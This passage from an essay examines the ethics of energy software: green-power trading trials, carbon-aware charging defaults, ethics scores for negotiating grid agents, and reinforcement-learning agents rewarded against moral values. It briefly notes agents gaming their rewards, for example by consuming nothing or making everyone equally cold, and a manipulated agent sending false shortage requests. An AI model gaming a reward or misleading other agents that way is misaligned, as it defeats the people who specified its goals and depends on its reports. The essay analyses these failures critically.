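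The best-known early project was the Brooklyn Microgrid in New York. Scott Kessler of its developer, LO3 Energy, told The World (2017) that neighbours could trade "energy and energy attributes". An attribute here is the right to say that one's electricity came from a particular source, and it can be traded without altering the flow of power.

One defence of green buying is that it encourages investment. If buyers pay more for power labelled as solar than its producers would otherwise earn, installing more panels may become worthwhile, which would add generation in later years. This works only if buyers actually pay a premium and keep paying it.

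Buying power with a green label can also be defended regardless of its consequences. Some people do not want their money to go to a coal company, just as a pacifist may refuse to own shares in an arms manufacturer even though somebody else will buy them. A label can satisfy that wish without changing how electricity is generated, but software that buys power for this reason should not then tell its owner how much carbon dioxide the purchase saved.

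### What people paid when they had the choice

The Brooklyn project had 50 participants in March 2017, according to *A Startup in Brooklyn Will Let People Collect and Trade Solar Power* (Kilpatrick, 2017). Two years later, Wörner, Ableitner and colleagues found no data on the Brooklyn market's results (*Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading in the Real World*, 2019). They had started their own trial, Quartierstrom, in January 2019 with 37 households in Switzerland. Buyers stated the highest price they would pay for local solar power, and prosumers, who both produce and consume electricity, stated the lowest price they would accept.

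*Bidding on a Peer-to-Peer Energy Market* covers a full year of the Swiss trial. Participants understood the market surprisingly well. They had said they intended to pay extra for local solar power, but almost all of them bid less than the utility's ordinary price.

A trial in Landau, Germany, had a similar result. *Empirical case study of a digitally enabled energy community with prosumers* (Staudt and Richter, 2025) reports on eleven households that traded for thirteen months. Participants could bid separately for local solar power and for power from a local gas-fired plant. The market treated the bids as votes on which source to sell first, and solar always won.

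Before the trial, all participants said they would pay a premium for local renewable power. The ordinary tariff was 23.7 cents per kWh, and the consumers' average bid for solar started at 25.1 cents. By the end, the average bid had fallen to 20.1 cents, and only two of the eleven households still offered more than the tariff. Those two had rarely used the system, so their higher bids may not reflect greater commitment.

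The participants still ranked solar above gas at the end of the year, but the gap between their average bids for the two sources nearly halved, from 5.4 cents to 3.0. Their average bid for gas fell from 19.7 to 17.1 cents.

Staudt and Richter suggest several explanations for the gap between what people said and what they bid. The app displayed the ordinary tariff next to the bid, and one participant reported bidding below it partly because the neighbours did. People who trade in a market may also stop thinking of the purchase in moral terms, or feel after a while that they have done enough. The trial had eleven volunteers, too few to separate these explanations or to prove much by itself. But the Swiss trial, which had more households and a different market design, found the same gap.

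These results suggest that a buying agent could misjudge how much its owner cares about greener power. *Introducing user preferences for peer-to-peer electricity trading through stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2023) describes a home energy manager that takes its owner's preferences from an experiment in which people choose between hypothetical offers. The two trials suggest that such experiments may overstate people's preferences. An agent that learned from its owner's bids would estimate after a year that the owner hardly cared, when the owner may only have been reacting to a number on the screen.

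Staudt and Richter propose asking people about the premium once a year instead of continually. That seems reasonable if the question includes the yearly cost, such as €20 for an extra 2 cents per kWh on 1,000 kWh, but otherwise it would amount to another survey.

They also had a program that learned by trial and error bid for two months on behalf of one household that had never changed its bid. It reduced the price the household paid in periods with local solar power from 16.4 to 16.2 cents per kWh. In a simulation where every household had such an agent, the price almost always fell to 11 cents, the amount a producer gets for feeding power into the grid, when there was more solar power than the households needed. When there was too little, the price nearly always rose to the ordinary tariff but no higher. The agents' objective did not reward paying a premium. If everyone used agents like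 these, the investment argument for green buying would fail, even if every owner wanted more solar power.

Charitable preferences also make a poor household's bill depend on how much its neighbours choose to give. *Peer-to-peer energy*, from the British energy-demand research centre CREDS, describes a pricing experiment in Germany and the UK in which people were willing to subsidise households in need. But it warns that when savings depend on individual choices rather than, for example, taxation, people with greater need may miss out.

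### Trading favours instead of money

A market that uses money also gives richer households more influence. In *Incentivising Prosocial Behaviour in Community Energy Using Multi-agent Systems*, Brooks, Powers and Borg (2025) simulated an alternative in which agents swap time slots without paying. The households share a renewable supply and use it for washing machines, dishwashers and dryers, which can usually wait. Each day, every household asks for four one-hour slots but gets four at random, which spreads consumption evenly. Its agent then tries to swap any unwanted slots.

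"Selfish" agents accept a swap only if it gives them a slot they asked for. "Social" agents also accept swaps that repay an earlier favour, as long as they lose nothing they wanted. At the end of each day, every agent compares itself with another agent chosen at random and may copy that agent's strategy if it did better. Each run continues until all the agents follow the same strategy.

| Simulated community | Runs out of 100 that ended all social | Requests met in those runs |
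|---|---|---|
| 96 households, requests spread evenly over the day | 100 | 84% |
| 96 households, real British demand | 56 | 72% |
| 24 households, real British demand | 84 | 62% |
| 192 households, real British demand | 1 | 73% |
| 96 people living alone, half of them pensioners | 90 | 75% |

Communities did better when cooperation became established. With real demand, the 96-household communities that turned selfish met only 58% of requests. Cooperation is harder when most people want the same hours, because they have little to swap. Mixing pensioners with younger people helped because the two groups wanted different hours. Size is also an obstacle, since two agents in a large community seldom meet often enough to return favours. An agent could also earn favours while social, then turn selfish and use them.

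This system is fairer than a market in that income plays no part and all households start the day with an equal chance of good slots. It also produces explanations that people can follow. For instance, a household could learn that its agent gave up a slot it did not need and can expect a favour in return. Moor regarded such justifications as the best evidence about an ethical agent. The Landau participants, who complained that they did not understand their market, might have welcomed these explanations. Robu, Flynn and colleagues warned in *Consider ethical and social challenges in smart grid research* (2019) that people who do not understand the benefits of such markets could be left behind.

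However, the agents have no information about why a household wants a slot, so they treat urgent laundry like any other. The simulation also assumes that the renewable supply is the same in every hour. A community that relied on solar panels would need a large battery to achieve that.

### Letting the charger wait

People are not very good at moving their consumption to better hours without automation. For part of the Landau trial, the utility cut its price for solar power from 20 to 10 cents between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The share of electricity that participants used in those hours hardly changed. Households that installed their own panels said they had moved consumption into the sunny hours, but their meters showed no such shift.

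Software can delay a household's electricity use until cleaner power is available. Apple's Clean Energy Charging, introduced for iPhones in the United States in 2022, is on by default. The phone receives a forecast of carbon emissions on the local grid and, if its owner regularly leaves it plugged in for long periods, delays part of the charge until cleaner hours. Apple explains this to users in general terms. A notice on the screen shows when the phone will be fully charged and lets the owner charge it immediately.

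A program like this chooses how much energy xₜ to draw in each hour t so as to minimise

e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ,

where eₜ is the emissions per kWh in that hour, on condition that the battery is full by the time its owner needs it. The deadline is a hard constraint, so convenience comes first and the climate only affects the choice among schedules that meet the deadline. This asks very little of the owner. Whether it helps anyone else depends entirely on the numbers the program uses for e.

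### Two measures of "clean"

Average emissions are the total emissions from generation in an hour divided by the electricity produced in that hour. A grid that gets half its electricity from coal at 820 grams per kWh and half from solar at 48 has an average of 434 grams. Marginal emissions are the extra emissions that one more unit of consumption causes at a given moment. They depend on which generator increases its output in response, which is rarely a solar panel because panels normally already produce all the power they can.

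The two measures can favour different hours. Suppose an electric car needs 10 kWh and can charge at 13:00 or at 19:00. At 13:00 solar power is plentiful, and average emissions are 200 grams per kWh. But the panels are already producing all they can, so an old gas plant that emits 450 grams per kWh would meet the extra demand. At 19:00 average emissions are 350 grams per kWh, and a more efficient gas plant that emits 400 grams per kWh would meet the extra demand.

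| Charging time | Emissions by the average measure | Emissions by the marginal measure |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 2.0 kg | 4.5 kg |
| 19:00 | 3.5 kg | 4.0 kg |

A program that uses averages charges the car at 13:00 and can report a saving of 1.5 kg. If the marginal figures are right, it has added 0.5 kg to the atmosphere. The averages in this example are correct, but they divide the emissions of existing generation among everyone who uses it, much as a green label divides the credit for existing solar power, and neither measures the effect of a household's own decision.

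The measures agree when there is a surplus. If the operator is curtailing solar panels at 13:00, their unused output can supply the car, so marginal emissions are close to zero.

### Which signal a charger should use

The obvious argument for the marginal measure is that it estimates how a change in consumption affects emissions. WattTime, a major provider of marginal estimates, and Microsoft have both promoted its use. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) likewise describes average figures as good for accounting but poor for planning the next day's consumption, because they leave out the limits of power lines and the grid's response to a large shift.

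The case against the marginal measure is mostly practical. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, argue that nobody can measure it or derive it from anything measurable, because many decisions and constraints determine which plant responds to a small change in demand. Providers have to estimate it with models, and different models can produce drastically different estimates. WattTime itself acknowledges that marginal emissions "are not directly measurable". Electricity Maps, another leading provider of emissions data, has stopped supporting the measure.

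Average emissions can be calculated from public data and are easier to forecast than marginal emissions. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compares two days a week apart in January 2023. Average emissions followed a similar pattern on both days, while marginal emissions varied significantly. A charger has to decide in the evening which hours of the night will be cleanest, so the difficulty of forecasting marginal emissions is a drawback to using them.

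These objections are strong for accounting, because two companies that use the same power at the same time should report the same emissions. They are weaker for a charger, which needs an estimate of the emissions its charging will cause, and even an exact average does not provide that. Wiesner and Kao accept that averages obscure how grids operate, and they want better marginal measures rather than a return to averages.

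Wiesner and Kao propose publishing how much surplus power is available. California's grid operator already reports hourly how much generation it curtails, by source and cause. A charger could use a forecast of that figure to wait for power that would otherwise be wasted, and to estimate roughly how much there would be. Wiesner and Kao also describe a coal plant that cannot slow down quickly when demand falls at night. Using its surplus would burn no extra coal, yet the marginal figure in their example is high because coal is the marginal source. This is a good objection to estimates that only look up the marginal plant's fuel, but by the definition of marginal emissions, the correct figure in those hours would be close to zero.

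There is also a longer-term argument for charging at 13:00. If more people use electricity at midday, solar power sells for more then, and developers have a reason to build more of it. That might outweigh an extra half kilogram today. Like the investment argument for green labels, this one needs evidence that the extra income is large enough to affect what gets built.

The best available rule for a household charger is probably to use surplus power when there is some, and otherwise to wait only if the marginal emissions estimates for the two hours differ widely. In the car example, they differ by 50 grams per kWh. If the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, the program has no good reason to prefer either hour.

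The choice becomes harder when many devices follow the same forecast. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so charging it in an hour when the grid emits 150 grams less carbon dioxide per kWh saves only about 2 grams. But if a hundred million phones moved a full charge into the same three hours, they would add about 500 MW of demand, the output of a power station. Staudt and Richter mention the risk of an "avalanche", in which so many appliances respond to one signal that a lack of demand turns into a lack of supply.

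Researchers have recently studied this problem in data centres, which can change their consumption by hundreds of megawatts. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) uses a full year of data on power stations in PJM's territory and finds that a single hourly number cannot describe the result of a change that large, because several plants with different emission rates respond to it. The error depends on the size of the change and on whether consumption rises or falls. *LACE-S* (2026) explains that operators calculate these signals from the plan they made before anyone shifted consumption, and would have to recalculate the dispatch with the new consumption to find the true effect. *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (2025) treats as an open question whether shifting consumption according to average signals reduces emissions effectively. A company that controls millions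 of chargers is in much the same position as a data centre, and could at least stagger their starting times and check afterwards how the power stations responded.

### Whether an off switch makes a default acceptable

Participants in the Swiss and German trials had to sign up, but Clean Energy Charging is on by default, and most iPhone owners never asked for it. Defenders of such defaults usually argue that anyone who dislikes them can switch them off.

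People often leave settings alone for reasons other than agreement. Two of the eight consumers in Landau never changed a bid in thirteen months, although they had volunteered and their bids affected their bills. On average, about three quarters of each consumer's changes came within a day of a report from the project team, so people mostly acted when something reminded them. Phone owners have less reason to pay attention, so the fact that most of them leave a setting on is weak evidence that they approve of it.

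On the other hand, a manufacturer cannot avoid choosing a default. Charging a phone at full speed as soon as its owner plugs it in is also a choice, and hardly anyone consciously agreed to that either. The manufacturer could ask every owner during set-up, but people tend to click through such questions, especially when there are many. In Switzerland, 35% of users preferred not to set their own prices and 30% wanted to, so some people would rather leave such decisions to software.

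A default therefore has to be justified by its effects. Delaying a phone's charge overnight barely inconveniences the owner, and most people would probably accept the delay if it really benefited others. Whether it does depends on the emissions measure, which owners cannot judge if they are told only that the energy is "cleaner". An owner who cares about the climate might want to switch the setting off on some evenings, as in the car example, but would need to know which measure the program uses and what it shows.

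The off switch also protects only the owner. If a poor forecast moves millions of charging sessions into hours when power is dirtier, people who live near the power station breathe more exhaust and can't turn the program off. The manufacturer owes them some evidence that the program reduces emissions, even if its customers are satisfied.

Owners have more at stake with a car. If the program waits until 3 a.m. to start charging, the battery may be nearly empty when someone needs to drive to a hospital at midnight, and switching the program off then would not charge the car in time. A safer default would charge the car immediately to a reserve, perhaps 30%, and delay only the rest of the charge.

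## An ethics score for negotiating grid agents: the Bremerhaven simulation

A household charger mostly affects its owner, but the agents that run a distribution grid, the local lines that supply a town, share out power among everyone connected to it. In *Enabling Moral Agency in Distributed Energy Management*, Stomberg and Tröschel (2024) proposed an ethics score that such agents can take into account as "a notion of goodness and fairness" when they negotiate. They added the score to WINZENT, an existing system of negotiating agents, and tested it in a simulation of a future city grid modelled on Bremerhaven, a port in northern Germany. The work is a research prototype and one of the few energy projects that openly set out to build machine ethics. Its stated aim is "explicit moral agency", which corresponds to the explicit ethical agents in Moor's classification.

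What a score can change depends on how the agents share out power without one.

### How the agents negotiate

At OFFIS, the research institute in Oldenburg behind this work, an agent usually manages one device, such as a battery, a heat pump or a circuit breaker. The agents negotiate how much each will contribute to a shared goal, such as using as much local renewable power as possible, without orders from a control centre.

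WINZENT appears to follow the Lightweight Power Exchange Protocol (LPEP), a set of rules for these negotiations. Veith developed an agent of this kind as doctoral research in *Universal Smart Grid Agent for Distributed Power Generation Management* (2017), and OFFIS has since extended the protocol. *Robust and Deterministic Scheduling of Power Grid Actors* (Frost, Veith and Fischer, 2020) describes how a negotiation runs.

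Suppose a block of flats will be 50 kW short between six and seven in the evening. Its agent forecasts the shortfall and requests 50 kW for that hour from neighbouring agents. The agent of a nearby battery can spare 30 kW, so it offers that amount and forwards a request for the remaining 20 kW to its own neighbours. The request spreads this way until the offers cover the full 50 kW. Messages follow a network laid out like the power lines, and the routing favours lines with low impedance, which waste less power.

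The agent for the flats collects the offers and looks for a combination that matches its shortage. It then accepts the offers it has chosen, and the agents that made them confirm or take this last chance to withdraw, for example because a forecast has changed. The designers call this sequence of request, offer, acceptance and confirmation a four-way handshake. An agent with a surplus starts the same exchange by announcing an offer and collecting requests.

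To find a combination, the agent cuts the offers into pieces and treats each piece as a yes-or-no choice. In the simplest case, it can only accept or reject a whole offer. Every extra piece makes the search longer. With power values of 5, 51 and 150, the original method divided everything by their greatest common divisor, 1, which produced 150 pieces. The 2020 version cuts only at the power values and produces three.

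The search always finds the best match among the offers the agent has received, but the agent has no information about how many others exist or how long to wait for them. The 2020 version therefore adds a timer. When it runs out, the agent covers as much of the shortage as it can with the offers it has. In a test with six agents, the timer was set to 0.02 seconds. Over 100 negotiations, the agents exchanged an average of 53.5 messages and finished in 0.018 seconds. A rival method took about as long, used 69 messages and could not guarantee the best match.

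The protocol has also been used outside the laboratory. In *Detecting and Analyzing Agent Communication Anomalies in Distributed Energy System Control*, Frost, Heiken and colleagues, including Tröschel, use it to schedule batteries, and an industry project has put their system into service. The paper came out several months before the one on the ethics score and mentions no moral ranking.

### Priorities the protocol already has

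LPEP contains no moral terms, but it still favours some consumers over others. Each agent passes on only what it cannot match, so neighbours tend to supply each other. This reduces power losses on the lines, but it also means that consumers around a solar plant may claim its whole surplus before the announcement reaches a clinic across town.

The outcome also depends on timing. An agent considers its existing commitments before making an offer, so a battery that has promised its energy to an office has none left for a clinic that asks a moment later. The timer also gives an advantage to agents with good data connections, because replies that arrive after it expires miss that round. A designer can lengthen the timer to hear from more agents. A test in the 2020 paper by Frost and colleagues simulated wireless delays of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds between each agent and its nearest access point. The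 agents found a solution every time, but the average negotiation took 0.046 seconds.

These rules are side effects of reducing messages and line losses, and nobody meant them as judgements about who deserves power. A moral score would have to compete with them.

### Where a score can enter

An agent could consult a score at several points in the handshake, with different results. If an agent with a shortage uses it to choose among offers, the score ranks sources, for example solar power before diesel. If an agent with a surplus uses it to choose among requests, the score ranks consumers. An agent could also use it at the confirmation stage, and withdraw an offer to an office because a clinic has since asked for the same power. This would protect consumers with urgent needs who ask late, but the office would have to start negotiating again, and every offer on the network would become less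 dependable.

None of this helps the clinic that never receives the announcement of a surplus. To reach it, agents would have to keep forwarding the announcement even after a nearby agent had matched it, which would mean sending more messages.

A single score covering both sources and consumers also has to weigh clean power against urgent need. An agent may have to choose between supplying a clinic from a diesel generator and supplying a shop from a solar panel. If the score adds a mark for clean power to a mark for urgent need, whoever set the two scales has already decided how much soot to accept for each hour of the clinic's electricity.

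An allocation can also be good but unfair. Suppose two blocks of flats compete for the same battery every evening, and one scores slightly higher because more of its residents are elderly. With a fixed score, the other block loses every time. The designer could raise a consumer's score after each refusal so that the two blocks take turns, but this would eventually put a car park ahead of a clinic unless the designer limited how far a score can rise. Such a limit would give the highest-scoring consumers strict priority and leave the rest open to trade-offs, which seems sensible for a local grid.

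### Three consumers and one battery

The following case and its scoring rule are invented. A neighbourhood battery announces that it can deliver 60 kW for an hour. A clinic, a block of flats that needs heating and a depot with delivery vans to charge all reply. Each will take its full request or nothing.

| Consumer | Request | Lost on the line | Power that arrives | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
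| Clinic | 40 kW | 1 kW | 39 kW | 3 |
| Flats | 60 kW | 2 kW | 58 kW | 2 |
| Depot | 60 kW | 1 kW | 59 kW | 1 |

Without a score, the battery's agent picks the request that delivers the most power, so the vans charge. The vans still charge if the score only breaks exact ties, because 59 and 58 are not tied and the agent therefore never uses the score.

A looser rule would treat any match within 2 kW of the best as equally good. The flats would then qualify alongside the depot and win because their ethics score is higher. This would deliver 1 kW less power but keep a building warm. The clinic would still get nothing, since its request is too small to fall within the 2 kW margin.

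If the score comes first, the clinic wins, and 20 kW of the battery's capacity goes unused in that hour. The battery can keep this energy for later, but if the 60 kW came from a solar plant with no storage, the unused energy would be lost.

An agent could also add v times the ethics score to the power delivered, where v is the number of kilowatts it will give up for one more point. The totals are 59 + v for the depot, 58 + 2v for the flats and 39 + 3v for the clinic. The depot has the highest total when v is below 1, the flats when v is between 1 and 19, and the clinic when v is above 19. As with the hospital's weight in the town with three feeders, a designer could choose a v that looks generous, such as 10, and the flats would still rank above the clinic.

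Much of the conflict disappears if the flats will accept a partial delivery. The clinic can then take 40 kW and the flats the other 20, and a little over 58 kW arrives in total, nearly as much as in the best technical match. LPEP can represent partial acceptance, so an engineer who wants to protect clinics might do more good by persuading other consumers to accept partial deliveries than by adjusting the score.

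### What unchanged efficiency can mean

Stomberg and Tröschel conclude that their agents can use the score "without impacting the overall efficiency and effectiveness" of the control system. This is easy to believe as far as computing is concerned, because the score adds only one number to a message and comparing two numbers takes almost no time.

The unchanged total is more surprising if it refers to power delivered. In the example, putting the score first cuts delivered power from 59 kW to 39 kW in that hour. A score that can override a better match must sometimes reduce the power delivered, so an unchanged total suggests either that the score mostly chose between nearly equal matches or that serious conflicts were rare in the simulated city. Both are plausible. A city grid with thousands of devices has many nearly equal matches, so a mild preference can shift a lot of power with little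 overall loss, as small charges did in the market that Sorin and colleagues simulated.

Conflicts are harder to avoid in a severe shortage, when few offers remain, which is also when a moral ranking is most useful. An average over ordinary days could therefore show no loss of efficiency even if the score caused a large loss in the few hours when it protected somebody. It would be more informative to report how long each kind of consumer went without power in those hours, with and without the score.

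The paper presents the Bremerhaven case as a demonstration that the concept is feasible. The stronger claim that the agents' decisions were morally better would also require some reason to think that the people of Bremerhaven would accept the ranking.

### False claims and private needs

Negotiating agents rely on information from one another. To test what happens when one agent misleads the rest, Frost, Heiken and colleagues manipulated a single agent in their battery system to start an unnecessary negotiation every minute. Message traffic roughly doubled. Other agents reserved power for a shortage that did not exist, and in a few cases they could then no longer meet their real commitments and had to request help themselves.

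That agent misstated only whether it had a problem. An ethics score also gives owners a motive to exaggerate how much their problem matters, because a depot that reports a clinic's score is treated like a clinic. A false score would also be harder to detect than a flood of requests, which shows up in the timing of messages, because a depot with a false score could send exactly as many messages as an honest one. The agents could reject any score that a utility or public authority had not certified, but the network would then depend on a central register, and its priorities would be out of date whenever the register was.

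Even honest scores can expose private information. OFFIS has shown that the kind of data agents exchange, such as heating profiles and machine use, can reveal a firm's working hours, and it warns that similar data can reveal when people are at home. If a household scores highly because someone there uses a breathing machine, the score reveals something about that person's health to every agent that receives it. OFFIS is developing ways for agents to calculate with encrypted data, and says the greatest challenge is keeping the calculations fast enough.

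Decisions are also hard to explain in a system with no central controller. OFFIS describes an agent that disconnects part of a grid and cuts off hundreds of households. Afterwards, somebody has to establish whether this prevented worse damage or was a malfunction, and the answer may lie in hundreds of small decisions by different agents. The institute says it is only beginning to explain such collective behaviour. A score would help with part of this. From the battery's log, an investigator could see that the clinic had scored 3 and the depot 1, but not why no other battery had offered the depot anything.

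### Whether machines should hold moral rules

Some philosophers think that engineers should not build such agents, or at least should not sell them. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins made the best-known case in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). In this debate, an artificial moral agent is a machine with some capacity for moral reasoning. They examined six reasons that machine ethicists give for building one: that such machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, that the public needs to trust machines, that they will stop people from using machines immorally, that they may reason better than humans, and that building them teaches us about morality. They found none of these convincing. They put the burden of proof on the builders and argued that commercial development should stop until somebody meets it.

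Their reply to the argument from harm is the most relevant to power grids. A machine can work in a morally significant situation without reasoning morally. Where it might injure someone, engineers should make it safe, and calling the result "moral" only adds human ideas that do not apply to it. If a machine is too complex or unpredictable to be made safe, people can keep it out of places where it could do serious damage. As for trust, people need to be able to rely on a machine, which is different from trusting it as they would a person.

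Several machine ethicists, including Susan and Michael Anderson and Alan Winfield, replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They disagreed with one another about the six reasons, and some had never held all of them, but they agreed that the scientific study of such agents is valuable. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because the pair's demand concerned commercial products. It would apply to a battery network sold to utilities but not to a simulation of Bremerhaven.

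Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan gave a longer defence in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They argued that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly, and that it is more useful to ask which kind of agent suits which setting and purpose than to judge for or against them in general.

Power grids are a useful test of the claim that safety is enough. In a shortage, every available plan may harm somebody, and no safety standard determines which plan is right, so someone has to rank the harms. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that people should do this in advance and give the machine a list. That is a good answer for most grids today, and it fits how utilities already plan load shedding. But the software would still contain moral priorities, and it would act on them within seconds, before anyone could step in.

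The remaining disagreement is over how much the agent should work out for itself. A fixed list needs no moral reasoning and is easy to check, but it cannot respond when the clinic's own generator fails or when the flats have gone without heat for two nights. An agent with an ethics score can respond if the score takes account of such facts, but its behaviour is harder to predict, and its owner may be tempted to say that the agent made the choice. On present evidence, there is a strong case for writing priorities down where people can read and dispute them, and an ethics score does that better than leaving a circuit off a list without explanation. The case for letting agents revise those priorities is much weaker, because mistakes would harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

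The phrase "explicit moral agency" also overstates what a score alone provides, since an agent that only reads a 3 and a 1 and picks the 3 barely meets Moor's standard.

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys work that integrates moral philosophy into an agent's decisions. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) surveys implementations of artificial moral agents as part of a research programme on Lower Saxony's energy system, so the energy researchers behind the ethics score are now contributing to machine ethics in general.

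### Negotiating the values as well as the power

WINZENT's agents use a score when they negotiate over power, but some researchers would have agents negotiate over the ethics as well. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier observe that most machine ethics assumes one moral agent facing one person, with principles that a designer knows beforehand. They expect more cases in which several parties share responsibility, and argue that a designer's principles will not be enough for those. For example, if a clinic on a local grid loses power, the owners of the batteries that made no offer, the utility that certified the scores and the programmers of the protocol have all contributed.

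*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) goes further and proposes that a system should keep eliciting and revising people's ethical preferences while it runs, and negotiate whenever those preferences conflict. This would deal with scores that go out of date, but the rules of negotiation can themselves favour some values over others.

In a power grid experiment in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), agents with different objectives negotiate how much power solar panels, diesel generators and batteries should supply. A mediator combines their proposals into a weighted average and rewards more flexible agents with more weight. The instructions for the agent that represents cost also include a warning that it will not be considered in future if ten rounds pass without agreement.

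Rewarding flexibility is a reasonable way to reach a deal about costs, but it works badly for an agent that has good reason not to concede. Suppose a cost agent proposes discharging a battery at 80 kW, while an agent that protects a clinic proposes only 20 kW, to save the rest for the night. With equal weights, the average is 50 kW. The cost agent has other ways to save money, so it makes concessions elsewhere and earns a weight of 3 against the clinic agent's 1. The average rises to 65 kW, and the clinic starts the night with less in reserve because its agent could not safely concede anything.

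## Agents that learn from several moral judges: the Ethical Smart Grid simulator

*Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Lyon, describes agents that learn by trial and error while other programs mark each of their actions against a moral value such as inclusiveness or affordability. The Bremerhaven agents, by contrast, negotiated with a score that somebody had to supply. The thesis is probably the fullest experimental study so far of moral priorities in energy software. It compares learning methods and ways of marking, and adds a procedure for consulting people when their values conflict. All the experiments take place in one simulated neighbourhood. *Ethical Smart Grid* (Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas, 2023) presents an open-source version of the simulator for other researchers to use.

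### A neighbourhood with its own hydropower

Chaput describes the neighbourhood in the chapter *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*. Every building is a prosumer, with solar panels, a small battery and an agent that manages its electricity. The buildings share a local network with its own source, such as a hydroelectric plant, and can also trade with the national grid. Local power is usually scarce. When the buildings together take more than the local network has, it buys the difference from the national grid.

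Every hour, each agent chooses six quantities at once: how much energy to consume from the local network, store from the local network, consume from its battery, give from its battery to the local network, buy from the national grid, and sell to the national grid. These choices affect the neighbours as well as the owner. For example, an office that fills its battery during a shortage leaves less energy for the households.

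To make its decisions, each agent receives eleven numbers. Three are private: the charge in its battery, its building's comfort in the previous hour, and its running balance of money. The other eight are the same for every agent and include the hour, the local energy available, the median comfort, and the share of buildings whose comfort is less than half the median. To protect privacy, Chaput did not let agents see a neighbour's comfort or bills.

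Comfort depends on how well a building's consumption meets its need. Chaput took the needs from public data on buildings in Anchorage, Alaska, and assumed that occupants needed whatever their type of building consumed in a given hour. In a real neighborhood, this assumption would harm families who cannot afford heating, because they use little electricity and the program would underestimate their need.

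The small version of the neighbourhood has 20 households, 5 offices and a school. The medium version has about 100 buildings.

### Four values and their rules

| Moral value | Rule in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | An action that improves the building's comfort is moral |
| Affordability | An action that makes the building pay too much is immoral |
| Inclusiveness | An action that makes comfort more equal across buildings is moral |
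| Environmental sustainability | An action that avoids buying from or selling to the national grid is moral |

Chaput took the four values from studies of what policymakers should consider when they plan smart grids, then reworded them from a household's point of view. Affordability originally meant that planners should design a grid in which people can take part without paying too much. In the simulator, it means that each household should keep its trading within its budget, so the responsibility moves from planners to households.

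The sustainability rule treats the national grid as the dirtier source, which is reasonable for a street with its own hydropower. But it also penalizes selling, even though a gas plant elsewhere may burn less fuel when the street exports spare solar power at noon. A rule based on emissions would reflect sustainability better, but it would raise the same dispute as with household chargers over whether to use average or marginal emissions figures.

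A different problem with inclusiveness is that its score can rise when some buildings lose comfort and none gain any. The simulator measures inequality with the Hoover index, the fraction of total comfort that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal, and subtracts it from 1 to get equity. If three buildings have comforts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, equity is 0.81. If the two comfortable buildings drop to 0.3, equity rises to 1. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The security-of-supply rule works against levelling down by rewarding comfort, which is a good reason to have more than one value.

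The index also counts buildings rather than people, so a cold school with hundreds of pupils lowers equity no more than a house with the same comfort level.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. People only have to be able to judge an action after the program takes it, not specify the right one in advance. In the thesis's *Introduction*, Chaput assumes that all the ethical knowledge in such a system must come from humans, so the agents can learn only what people put into the reward.

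A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After each step, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation),

where r is the reward, α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much the future counts. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, an old estimate of 2, a reward of 0.8 and a best next value of 3 give a new estimate of 0.8 + 2.1 = 2.9. The last term discourages short-sighted behaviour. An agent that empties its battery at five o'clock to help the neighbours may earn a good reward at once, but its estimate will fall if the house is cold at six.

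The eleven observations can take infinitely many values, too many for a table with a finite number of rows. Chaput's first contribution, in the chapter *Learning behaviours*, is a pair of algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, that avoid this problem. They extend a method Smith published in 2002.

QSOM sorts observations with a self-organising map, a grid of typical situations that move during training towards those the agent meets. The best version had 144 typical situations in this map and nine typical actions in another, so its table of situation-action pairs had 1,296 cells. To find better actions, the agent adds a small random change to the action it has chosen. If the result is better than the agent estimated, the typical action moves towards the changed version. QDSOM does the same with "dynamic" maps, which are designed to reorganise quickly when the data suddenly change.

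Most learning programs explore less over time and eventually settle on fixed behaviour. Chaput disabled this decline in both algorithms, because moral expectations change and an agent that has stopped learning cannot adapt to them. On a real street, the agents would keep trying random variations indefinitely, and some of those would leave somebody colder or poorer for an hour.

### How well the agents learned

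Chaput compared the two algorithms with DDPG and MADDPG, established methods that use neural networks. MADDPG also pools every agent's data during training. All four learned from the same formulas, and each ran ten times in every scenario. The table gives average scores for the small neighbourhood with a full year of seasonal demand. A score of 1 is roughly the best possible result for the neighbourhood as a whole.

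| What the reward measured | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity of comfort | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Avoiding over-consumption | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Over-consumption and comfort, added 80:20 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Over-consumption and comfort, multiplied | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| A reward that changed once | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A reward that changed twice | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

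QSOM did best almost everywhere, though DDPG matched it on over-consumption in three of the four scenarios. The results for single values are weak evidence of good behaviour. As Chaput points out, an agent can avoid over-consumption by consuming nothing, and the equity score would be just as high if everyone were equally cold. The combined rewards are a better test, because comfort and restraint conflict when power is scarce.

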